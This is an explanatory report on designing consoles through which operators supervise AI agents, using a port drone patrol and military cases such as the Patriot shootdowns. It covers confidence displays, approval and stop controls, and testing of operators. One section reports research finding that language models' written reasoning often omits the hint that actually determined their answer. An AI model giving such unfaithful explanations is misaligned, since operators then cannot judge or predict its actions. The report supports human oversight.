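Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people find numerical probabilities confusing, and recommend considering ranges and graphics instead. In one air traffic study they cite, Bass and others found that showing the spread of likely speeds and headings around an aircraft worked better than showing a single probability from the automated system, even when the system also displayed the logic behind its figure. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly change accuracy.

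An interface can also show how reliable the agent's information is. Rovira and others coloured each source green, yellow or red for reliability, based on factors such as the weather and the age of the data. When the work became demanding, performance fell less among people with this display than among people without it.

Designers can also compress too much into one symbol. De Visser and others created an icon that combined five kinds of information about how far to trust a recommendation, including the known risk and the quality of the evidence. Chen and colleagues warn that operators would have too many combinations to remember, and that combinations with different meanings could look almost the same.

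Wording also affects decisions, because people tend to take more risks when a choice is presented as a loss than when the same odds are presented as a gain. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that military displays show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. This makes sense for a commander choosing between plans, but less for a supervisor deciding whether a plan needs a backup, since the chance of failure is the reason to have one. The port could show both, for example "In time 9 times out of 10, too late once".

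Even a well-labelled figure covers only what the agent has data about. The agent in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was wrong because of messages it had not taken into account, so its estimate of success could not have included them. If a harbour pilot radios that a crane is about to swing across drone 4's route, the planning agent's 90% will not change. A short note beside the figure, such as "Does not include radio messages", would remind the operator to allow for them.

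The port also needs to check whether the agent's figures are accurate. An agent is well calibrated if the events it rates at 90% happen about 90% of the time. If the drones arrive on time in only 70 of 100 cases where the agent predicted a 90% chance, the agent is clearly overconfident, and the console should display something nearer 70%. Ten cases would be too few to judge, because even if the true chance were 90%, there would be a 7% chance of seven or fewer on-time arrivals.

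This check is practical for arrival times, because drones make many trips every night. It is much harder for the chance that a boat is hostile, since a port may go years without an attack. In that case, the console could show which evidence is missing instead of a percentage that nobody could verify.

### How much to show by default

Designers can show all of an agent's reasons all the time, or show its plan and let the operator ask for the reasons. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* takes the second approach. Controllers would see each aircraft's intended path and the points at which the agent expects to issue instructions. The agent's designers argue that controllers can tell from the paths whether aircraft will stay apart, and that showing the full reasoning would burden them unnecessarily.

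A separate display shows the agent's full reasoning and is intended mainly for training and for review after a session. Its timeline links each predicted conflict to its type, the strategy the agent chose and the resulting changes to the plan. Instructors could step through the timeline and compare the agent's choices with their own. In walkthroughs, controllers found the agent's strategies broadly similar to their own reasoning, but they have not yet tested either display.

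The second RoboLeader experiment gives this approach some indirect support, because reasons mattered little once people could see the hazards on both routes. A controller who can see every intended path is in a similar position. The weakness is that people ask for reasons only when something looks wrong, so a controller has no cause to ask about a bad plan that looks normal on the map.

An intended path also doesn't show why the agent chose it. The air traffic agent tries its strategies in a fixed order of priority and accepts the first complete plan that stays safe in simulation, so its plan could be safe but longer than necessary. The accurate reason to display for such a plan is "first option that passed the safety checks", because "best option" would mislead the controller.

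The port's planning agent depends more on assumptions that the map doesn't show, such as when the next ferry will arrive. By default, its display could show the plan, the expected outcome, and the assumption that would most change the decision if false. For drone 4, that assumption might appear as "Assumes the boat keeps its speed". The operator could open everything else with one click.

The design team should decide in advance which assumption the interface shows for each kind of decision, because an agent left to choose might omit one it had overlooked. The team could also list situations in which the interface shows the agent's reasons automatically, such as when a plan leaves a sector unwatched for more than two minutes.

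After a month, the port should check how often operators opened the reasons. Frequent use may mean the default display is missing something. If nobody opened them, the default display may be enough, or operators may have stopped checking. The team could find out which by staging a wrong recommendation whose error shows only in the reasons.

### Why language models are different

Most of the evidence on transparency comes from agents scripted by researchers. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the information supporting each recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The "dense fog" that RoboLeader cited was likewise a hazard marked on the participant's map. Participants had to judge whether the agent's stated reasons were good enough, but never whether those reasons had actually produced its recommendation.

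The air traffic agent follows written rules, so its software can record why it acts. Each instruction belongs to a manoeuvre from a known list, and the software records the condition that triggered it. The display can take the reason directly from that record. The reason may be poor, for example because the simulation used the wrong wind, but it is the one the agent acted on.

A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces the rest of its text. The explanation may or may not describe what led to the recommendation. Researchers call it faithful if it does.

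In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

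Newer models have replaced both of these, and the percentages may not apply to them. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from assigning drones. But the experiment shows that a readable, sensible explanation can leave out the factor that determined the answer, and an operator reading it would have no way to tell.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the operator uses the explanation for. To judge a single plan, the operator mainly needs to know whether the facts in the explanation are true and sufficient. If drone 4 has a night camera, enough battery and time to arrive, sending it may be a good decision whatever led the agent to choose it. Faithfulness matters more when the operator uses past explanations to predict what the agent will do next. Suppose the explanation mentions the night camera, but the agent chose drone 4 because it came first in a list. The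 operator would believe that the agent checks for night cameras, and might not check the next time, when the first drone in the list has none.

The port's team can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. The agent's stated reason for passing over drone 3 is that the drone has no night camera. The team edits a copy of the night's data to give drone 3 a night camera, then asks for a new recommendation. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the team runs each version ten times. If the agent recommends drone 4 ten times with the original data and nine times with the changed data, the camera probably had little to do with its choice. If it switches to drone 3, the camera probably did matter. The test can reveal only the influences the team varies, so the team should also change details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the list.

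As with drone positions, the facts on the display should come from ordinary software, not the model. The model's explanation can sit below them under a label such as "Agent's explanation", so that the operator doesn't mistake it for a record of how the agent made the choice. A confidence figure that the model writes should also sit below the facts, under a similar label, until the port has compared enough of the model's predictions with what happened.

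## Designing approval, veto and stop controls

An explanation is useful only if the operator can still act on it. When the port's planning agent recommends sending drone 4 to film track 27, the system can be designed to handle the recommendation in three ways. Under approval, the agent waits for the operator to approve before sending the drone. Under veto, it sends the drone unless the operator objects within a set time. Under free action, it sends the drone immediately, within limits a person set beforehand, and reports what it has done.

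Cummings and colleagues call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". Approval is level 5 and veto is level 6 on the ten-step scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. The main difference is that an action subject to veto goes ahead if nobody answers, whereas one that needs approval does not.

### Assigning a control to each action

Designers can start by supposing that the operator is on the phone and misses the message. They then have to decide whether a wrong action going ahead would be worse than a right one not happening. This depends on how much harm the action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time there is.

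| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the operator undo it? | Time to decide | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to charge, leaving a gap of under two minutes | A brief gap in coverage | Yes | Minutes | Free action |
| Bring home a drone with a failing motor | An unwatched sector | Yes, by sending another drone | Seconds | Free action, with an immediate message |
| Leave the ferry terminal unwatched for ten minutes | Somebody gets in unseen | No, because nobody can film those minutes later | Minutes | Approval |
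| Send drone 4 to film track 27 | The harbour entrance is unwatched until drone 6 arrives | Mostly | 30 seconds | Approval or veto |
| Call out the patrol boat | The crew is unavailable elsewhere | Not quickly | Minutes | Operator only |

Drone 4 is the hardest case. The port's working agreement leaves the launch decision to the operator, so if the operator is busy for 30 seconds, the picture will come too late. If the drone instead launched unless the operator vetoed it within 20 seconds, it would leave with 10 seconds to spare. The port could reasonably change the agreement, because an unnecessary flight has little downside.

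A short deadline justifies a veto control only when a wrong action does little harm. Many weapon decisions have short deadlines and can cause irreversible harm. Designers can sometimes split such a decision so that the agent takes the reversible steps at once and a person decides on the rest. At the port, the agent could send the drone and tell the patrol boat's crew to get ready, but let the operator decide whether to call out the boat.

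Veto also depends on the operator noticing the message. Suppose the operator sees 80% of veto messages in time and recognises 70% of the errors among them:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The operator would stop 56% of the wrong actions. Under approval, an unnoticed request causes only a delay.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* assigns permissions by type of work. Agents doing administrative work could search and compile non-sensitive data with few restrictions, while agents in tactical use could only raise alerts and make suggestions. This scheme is easy to administer, but one tactical console may control both a camera and a missile, which need different rules.

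Airlines have found similar problems with broad categories. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a US aviation report on airlines that defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. Several of these airlines later dropped the hierarchy because pilots combine features, such as the autopilot and automatic throttle, in ways that don't fit it.

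Designers also need to enforce the table outside the agent, because an agent that misreads a rule will break it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes languages for writing precise rules about which actions need prior authorisation. A separate checker applies these rules when the model's output turns into a command, and blocks any action that breaks them.

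### When the recommendation is wrong

Approval protects the port only if the operator rejects bad requests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough against other evidence, makes operators less likely to reject them.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested for it while designing a console for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. The Navy expected a single strike to involve up to 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, the controller would have to choose which missile to divert.

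Sixty-four engineering students made this choice twice, using a paper sketch of the display. The sketch was a table of missiles and targets, with the time left to decide in each cell. In one trial, it also had circles ranking three candidate missiles from white (poor fit) to black (best). For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because of an intelligence report that the ranking software could not use.

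Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but not significantly more accurately. They made significantly more mistakes with a wrong ranking than with a right one (p = .024). They took about as long in either case, so the conflicting report did not make them noticeably more careful. Some of the extra mistakes could be due to difficulty rather than bias, because students with the wrong ranking had an extra report to consider. The students were also novices who saw the ranking only once.

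Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from the next prototype. The software would still find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, a tedious task with clear rules, but the controller would choose among them without advice. The port could likewise list every drone with a night camera that can arrive in time. This works well with three candidates, but with thirty the operator might need the ranking to decide before the deadline.

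Time pressure may increase reliance on automated decision aids. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues had people plan missile strikes with software that could do part of the work. Under time pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

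Removing the person from the decision can also make them slower at monitoring. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants responded faster on a monitoring task when a computer found and identified targets and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon than they did under full automation. This supports leaving the release of weapons to the pilot.

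A 2014 meta-analysis looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means the measure rose as automation increased.

| Measure | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | −.34 |
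| Situation awareness | −.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −.24 |

More automation improved performance while it worked, but left people less aware of the situation and less able to take over when it failed. This trade-off was stronger in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +.68 with normal performance and −.90 with performance after a failure, although the second figure seems to come from only two experiments.

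An agent that recommends a single action has already crossed this line, even if it waits for approval. The operator still makes the final decision, but may no longer work through the options, and so may be less prepared to take over.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these results apply to complex professional work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. When they considered those four together with their own unpublished experiment with licensed nuclear operators, they found little sign of a consistent effect. In the nuclear experiment, awareness improved with more automation.

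Their criticism is a good reason not to use the correlations to predict what will happen at a port, but it isn't evidence that professionals recover well. Only one of the five experiments measured performance after a failure. It studied air traffic controllers and found no effect.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with it as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

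Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an engagement.

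On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. It adds that their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply, and that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

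It isn't clear whether the Patriot crew failed to veto an automatic engagement or approved one they should have rejected. Cummings and colleagues report that crews typically left Patriot in automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject an engagement, and that people blamed this mode for the shootdowns. But according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. Either way, the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so asking for their approval might have changed little.

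The British inquiry found several contributory causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery was working alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through another battery, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

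"No reply" was also ambiguous, because it could have meant a hostile missile or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. The battery could send the encrypted request, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler request that all coalition aircraft used. A better display would have shown "No reply to encrypted request. Simple codes not loaded", so the crew knew they had made only one of the two checks.

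Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado because, according to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew, and the screen showed nothing to help them weigh the two risks.

The US investigation concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

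The second shootdown is a clearer case of veto. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only wanted to prepare. But because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

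An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed the board's view to hindsight. The officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, which makes this a mode error. A control labelled "Ready: will fire at one target immediately" would have made the consequence clear.

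The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put both losses in context. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its alarms.

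The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with crews trained to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an earlier Army briefing went further and recommended operating Patriot manually. Manual operation would be safer for friendly aircraft but could leave too little time to stop a ballistic missile.

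### When requests arrive faster than anyone can check them

Approval also fails when there are too many requests. In a hypothetical case called "When approval becomes a rubber stamp", *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes a system that keeps reassigning tasks as military units change status. The system's output determines how many items each officer has to monitor, regardless of staff size. Officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. If they approve almost everything, the system is effectively making the decisions.

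Suppose each request at the port takes 45 seconds to check, 2% of requests are wrong, and the operator catches 70% of the wrong ones.

| Requests an hour | Checking time | Wrong requests | Wrong requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 minutes | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 120 | 90 minutes | 2.4 | 0.72 |

About 0.7 wrong actions an hour would get through at the higher rate, or nearly six in an eight-hour shift. Even this is optimistic, because nobody can do 90 minutes of checking in an hour. If the operator checks 80 requests properly and approves the other 40 unread, the number rises to:

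(80 × 0.02 × 0.3) + (40 × 0.02) = 1.28 an hour

The calculation also assumes that the operator has no other work. By the earlier estimate, looking after the eight drones takes about 53 minutes of every hour, so even 40 requests would be too many unless they replaced some of that work.

The approval rate rises when a system becomes more reliable, but also when operators approve out of habit, so a high rate doesn't show whether anyone is checking. An operator who catches 70% of the errors approves 98.6% of requests, while one who reads nothing approves 100%. At 120 requests an hour, the difference is fewer than two rejections in one hour and about 13 in eight hours. The port should therefore record every rejection with its reason and review whole shifts instead of single hours.

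**Grouping requests.** The planning agent could combine the 120 requests into 30 groups of four related drone movements. If each group takes 75 seconds to check, the total falls to 37.5 minutes. But the operator may miss one bad movement among three good ones, and so needs to be able to reject part of a group. An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that overloaded decision-makers will also start grouping requests themselves and defer too much to the AI's advice, leaving only an illusion of human control.

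**Limiting the rate.** The port could limit the agents to 40 requests an hour. If they kept producing 120 and stored the rest, 80 would be waiting after the first hour, many of them out of date. The agents would have to drop or merge requests as the situation changed, and choose which to send first. The operator would not see dropped requests unless the console listed them.

**Narrowing permissions.** The port could stop the agents from proposing certain actions, such as swapping two drones that are both working normally. This would reduce the number of requests but also rule out some useful improvements. The port could instead widen permissions, letting the agents carry out harmless actions without asking, within tight limits. If this covered 80 of the 120 requests, the operator would have 40 left to check and would let through only 0.24 wrong ones an hour, but the agents would also make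 1.6 unchecked mistakes an hour. Total mistakes would rise, but serious ones would fall if the port had judged correctly which actions were harmless.

The port could also add a second operator at busy times. That costs more in wages, and the two would have to agree who answers which requests.

### What an approval screen must show

The Patriot crew had a symbol, a missing reply and a minute to decide. An approval screen should also make clear what will happen, why it might be wrong and what waiting would cost. For drone 4, it might show:

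| Item | On the screen |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Drone 4 flies to track 27, with its route and destination highlighted on the map |
| The effect on everything else | Harbour entrance unwatched until drone 6 arrives |
| The main evidence and its age | Heading for the fuel jetty (radar, 2 seconds ago) |
| What nobody has checked | No camera has viewed the boat, and nobody has called it by radio |
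| The deadline, and what happens after it | 0:30 left. Without an answer, drone 4 stays |
| Whether the operator can reverse it | Yes, at any time |
| The alternatives | Call the boat by radio, or call out the patrol boat |

The line about the deadline is particularly important if the console uses both approval and veto. Without it, an operator who thinks silence means "no" might ignore a request that will go ahead without a reply.

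An operator who judges a request correctly can still press the wrong button. If urgent requests move to the top of the list, one may slide under the pointer just as the operator clicks. The list should stay still while the pointer is over it, and the interface should ignore clicks on a new request for the first half-second. The approve and reject buttons should be far apart, and the Enter key should not trigger either. The approve button should name the action, as in "Call out patrol boat", because the meaning of "OK" depends on the window.

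Many systems ask "Are you sure?" after every click, so people soon learn to click twice and the question no longer catches mistakes. The port could reserve a second step for actions that nobody can undo, and make it different from the first, for example by having the operator select the boat again on the map. For reversible actions, an "Undo" button is faster and protects better against mistakes, since people often notice one just after they make it.

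### Pause, recall and takeover

An operator who has approved a bad action, or missed the chance to veto one, needs a way to stop it. "Stop" can mean several things, so the console should have a separate control for each.

| Control | What it does to a drone | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The drone hovers where it is | Its battery keeps draining, or it is blocking a helicopter's path |
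| Recall | The drone flies home | Its sector is unwatched |
| Takeover | The operator flies it by hand | Nobody is watching the other seven |

The operator should be able to pause one drone, a group or all of them. Pausing all eight because one is misbehaving would leave the port with very poor coverage, and an operator who knows this may hesitate to press the button.

Stopping also takes time. Suppose a drone flying at 12 metres per second heads for a restricted area. The operator needs five seconds to notice and two to press "Pause", the command takes one second to arrive, and the drone brakes steadily for two:

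(5 + 2 + 1) × 12 + (2 × 6) = 108 metres

If the boundary on the map is less than 108 metres from where the drone could do harm, the operator can't be relied on to stop it, so the drone also needs its own software limit.

The pause command should go straight to the drones rather than through the planning agent, which may have failed. As with any order, the console should show a drone as "paused" only when its measured speed is zero.

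Stopping the planning agent is more complicated because it works through other agents. A pause that stops it from making new plans may leave earlier orders running. Designers must decide whether the pause also cancels queued orders and work the agent has passed to other software. Stopping partway can also be worse than finishing. If the operator pauses the agent after drone 4 has left the harbour entrance but before drone 6 sets off, no drone covers the entrance. The console should show which steps are complete, which are not, and which the operator can reverse.

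When the operator takes over a drone, the planning agent must stop sending it orders, or the drone will receive conflicting ones. The screen should show what the drone was doing, its last few commands and anything urgent, such as a low battery. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, studies of remote supervision consistently find that the time available is one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over, often more important than their experience. A warning 20 seconds earlier may therefore help more than extra training. To hand the drone back, the operator should press a button, and the agent should make a new plan from the drone's current position instead of resuming the old one.

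These controls should look and work the same throughout the console. They should also stay the same after an upgrade, because in an emergency an operator will reach for "Pause" where it used to be. *CSET's AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends consistent design and advises designers to explain any departure from it to existing users.

### When the link fails

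None of these controls works if the drone can't receive commands. The port therefore needs to decide in advance what each agent will do if it loses its link, and the best response depends on the job. Drone 5 could keep watching the fuel jetty until it has just enough battery to return. A drone on its way to an unknown boat could turn back, because nobody would be able to see its pictures.

If all the drones are set to respond in the same way, a single failure can trigger that response in all of them. If the port's radio base station failed, eight drones set to return home would leave the whole harbour unwatched. An attacker could cause the same result by jamming the radio. The port could have the drones return a few at a time, but it would receive no live pictures from those that stayed.

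Veto controls need a rule for lost links. If the link fails after drone 4 announces what it will do, the operator's "no" can't get through, so the drone should not treat silence as consent. The countdown should run only while the drone is receiving a regular signal from the console, and the drone should cancel the action if the signal stops.

As with an old track, the map should show each lost drone's last known position and when it was recorded. It should also show the drone's programmed response, such as "Returning home, expected 02:14", marked as a prediction. When the link returns, the drone should report what it did while disconnected, and only then accept new orders. The console should prompt the operator to confirm any old order still waiting.

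### What the rules require

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 version). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

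The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must normally review such weapons. Exceptions include some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that Patriot and the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis system have been able to select and engage targets on their own for decades. The directive also bars an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon from selecting new targets for itself if it loses its link.

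The directive doesn't cover the port's unarmed drones. Software that only proposes targets, such as Agent Network, doesn't meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon either, so the quality of the approval screen probably depends more on the contract and other rules. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2023 version of the directive as the standard reference. A design team should check for later amendments before building to it.

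Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for high-risk systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two people generally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

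The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A supplier that sold the same console to a navy and a civilian port could use the exemption only for the navy's console. Even without the exemption, the port's console might not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity, but has no entry for harbour patrols.

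The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for applying Article 14 to most listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. A team working in December 2026 therefore needs to confirm which date applies to its system. Building the stop control now would be sensible whichever date applies, because adding one later may mean redesigning how the agents receive orders.

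### Human control or human command

A dispute about how closely a person should direct a weapon underlies these rules. Supporters of "meaningful human control" want a person to have enough information, time and authority to make a real decision about the use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

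Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that control depends on machines having little autonomy and a person managing every detail, which becomes impractical as robots grow more capable and numerous. Their model is mission command, which many Western armed forces use. The commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to choose the method.

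Research on human error gives them some support. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA concludes that having a person decide on each shot won't remove the risk to civilians. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the most important dangers come from how people and machines interact, above all from automation bias.

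The argument for control is that command depends on qualities machines may lack. Mission command requires mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem and subordinates who use their initiative responsibly. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. A human subordinate who misunderstands an order may notice that something is wrong and ask, and can be held responsible for the result. Nobody can discipline a drone, so the commander would be responsible for choices they neither made nor saw.

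Patriot's history doesn't settle the dispute. Requiring a person to approve the shot might have saved the F/A-18, but it might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed the symbol on their screen.

Control requires a good approval screen for each important action, while command requires a clear way to set goals and limits and to see whether the agents are staying within them. The port uses command when it lets the planning agent rearrange drones without asking, and control when it reserves the patrol boat for the operator. Before the agent acts on a new instruction, the console should list the actions the agent now treats as allowed without approval, so that the operator can correct any misunderstanding.

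## Testing whether operators can supervise through the interface

An operator may miss the one bad order in a night shift even if the console has a clear approval screen, a pause button and a list of permitted actions. Before the port puts its agents into service, somebody has to test the operators and the console together and judge whether the combination is fit for use. Several measures are available for this, and each fails to detect some problems.

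| Measure | What testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) | Freeze a simulation at random moments, blank the screens and ask about the situation | Whether the operator would have acted on the knowledge |
| SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique) | Ask operators afterwards to rate their own understanding and attention | Anything the operator never noticed |
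| NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) | Ask operators to rate six aspects of the work, such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration | An operator whose workload is low because they have stopped checking |
| Bedford scale | Ask operators to rate their spare capacity from 1 to 10 | What the operator does with the spare capacity |
| Time to notice and intervene | Stage a fault and time the response | Why the operator was slow |
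| Quality of reliance | Mix known errors with sound recommendations and record which ones the operator rejects | Kinds of error that the testers didn't plant |

### What operators know and what they think they know

A SAGAT question at the port might be "Which sectors have no camera on them?" (level 1), "Which boat is the greatest concern?" (level 2) or "Which drone will have to leave next?" (level 3). The score is the share of correct answers. A related method, SPAM, leaves the screens on. The operator accepts a question at a quiet moment, and testers time the correct answers. SPAM gives operators credit for knowing where to look, which seems a fair way to test a console designed so that they don't have to memorise eight battery levels.

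*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that both methods are reliable and predict performance about equally well. It relies on meta-analyses by Endsley (*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, 2021) and by Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022). Because Endsley devised SAGAT, the similar result from a separate team strengthens the finding.

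SAGAT needs a simulator or a short exercise, because testers have to pause the task and can't pause a working harbour. It also measures only the knowledge that testers thought to ask about, and that knowledge doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

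SART is much cheaper, because operators just fill in a questionnaire. Its score combines their ratings of how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they supplied:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

In 2009, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, compared SART with SAGAT. Twenty undergraduates used a command-and-control test system to mark buildings, routes, hostile areas and incidents on a map, using reports from simulated agents in the field. The average SART score was:

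13.5 − (13.9 − 20.15) = 19.75

By this formula, a student could raise the score by concentrating harder, without learning anything more about the map.

On average, the students correctly placed 85% of the markers but answered only 11.35 of the 24 SAGAT questions. No one answered more than one level 3 question correctly. A tester who looked only at the finished maps would have greatly overestimated what the students knew.

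SAGAT scores rose with map accuracy (a correlation of .66). SART and NASA-TLX scores had no significant correlation with accuracy, and SART had none with SAGAT. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about .45 to be significant, so the study could have missed weaker ones. The SAGAT correlation may also be inflated, because many SAGAT questions concerned the same buildings and incidents that the students were marking.

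Self-ratings can help a designer find an irritating screen, but they are poor grounds for certifying one. Green and colleagues write that the SART survey predicts mission performance only weakly, and that critics argue it largely measures workload. They warn against relying on surveys when awareness is critical to a system's purpose, as it is in most command and control. In the RoboLeader experiment on agents' reasons, the group that gave the agent its lowest trust and usability ratings caught the most errors.

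### Workload and response times

With the Bedford scale, the operator answers a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the workload was tolerable, and then rates the workload from one (trivial) to ten (the operator had to abandon the task). NASA-TLX gives more detail about the source of the workload, which helps when two designs get the same overall score.

High workload is itself a warning sign. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in a task with unmanned inspection vehicles. Low workload is harder to interpret, because an operator who approves everything without reading it also has a low workload. Testers should therefore never pass a console on low workload alone.

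Response times are more objective, but testers have to decide when to start timing. At the port, they should start when evidence of the fault first reaches the screen, because any delay before that comes from the sensors or software. They should also record separately when the operator notices the fault, when the operator acts and when the drone responds.

Average response times can hide the worst failures because they leave out faults the operator never noticed. Suppose an operator handles four staged faults in 8, 10, 12 and 14 seconds and never notices a fifth. The average of the recorded times is 11 seconds, well within a 30-second deadline. It is more useful to report the share of faults the operator handled in time, which is four out of five.

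### The planted-error test

The most direct way to test reliance is to give operators recommendations that the testers already know are right or wrong. Suppose the port's planning agent makes 100 recommendations, 20 of which are planted errors. The operator rejects 14 of the errors and 8 of the 80 sound recommendations.

- Hit rate: 14 ÷ 20 = 70%
- False-alarm rate: 8 ÷ 80 = 10%

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime. A function called z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve:

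d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.8

A d-prime of zero means the operator rejects errors no more often than sound advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the same formula for people who check AI-assisted work. A perfect hit rate would make d-prime infinite, so the paper adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. Catching all 20 errors then counts as 20.5 ÷ 21, or 98%. Testers adjust the false-alarm rate the same way.

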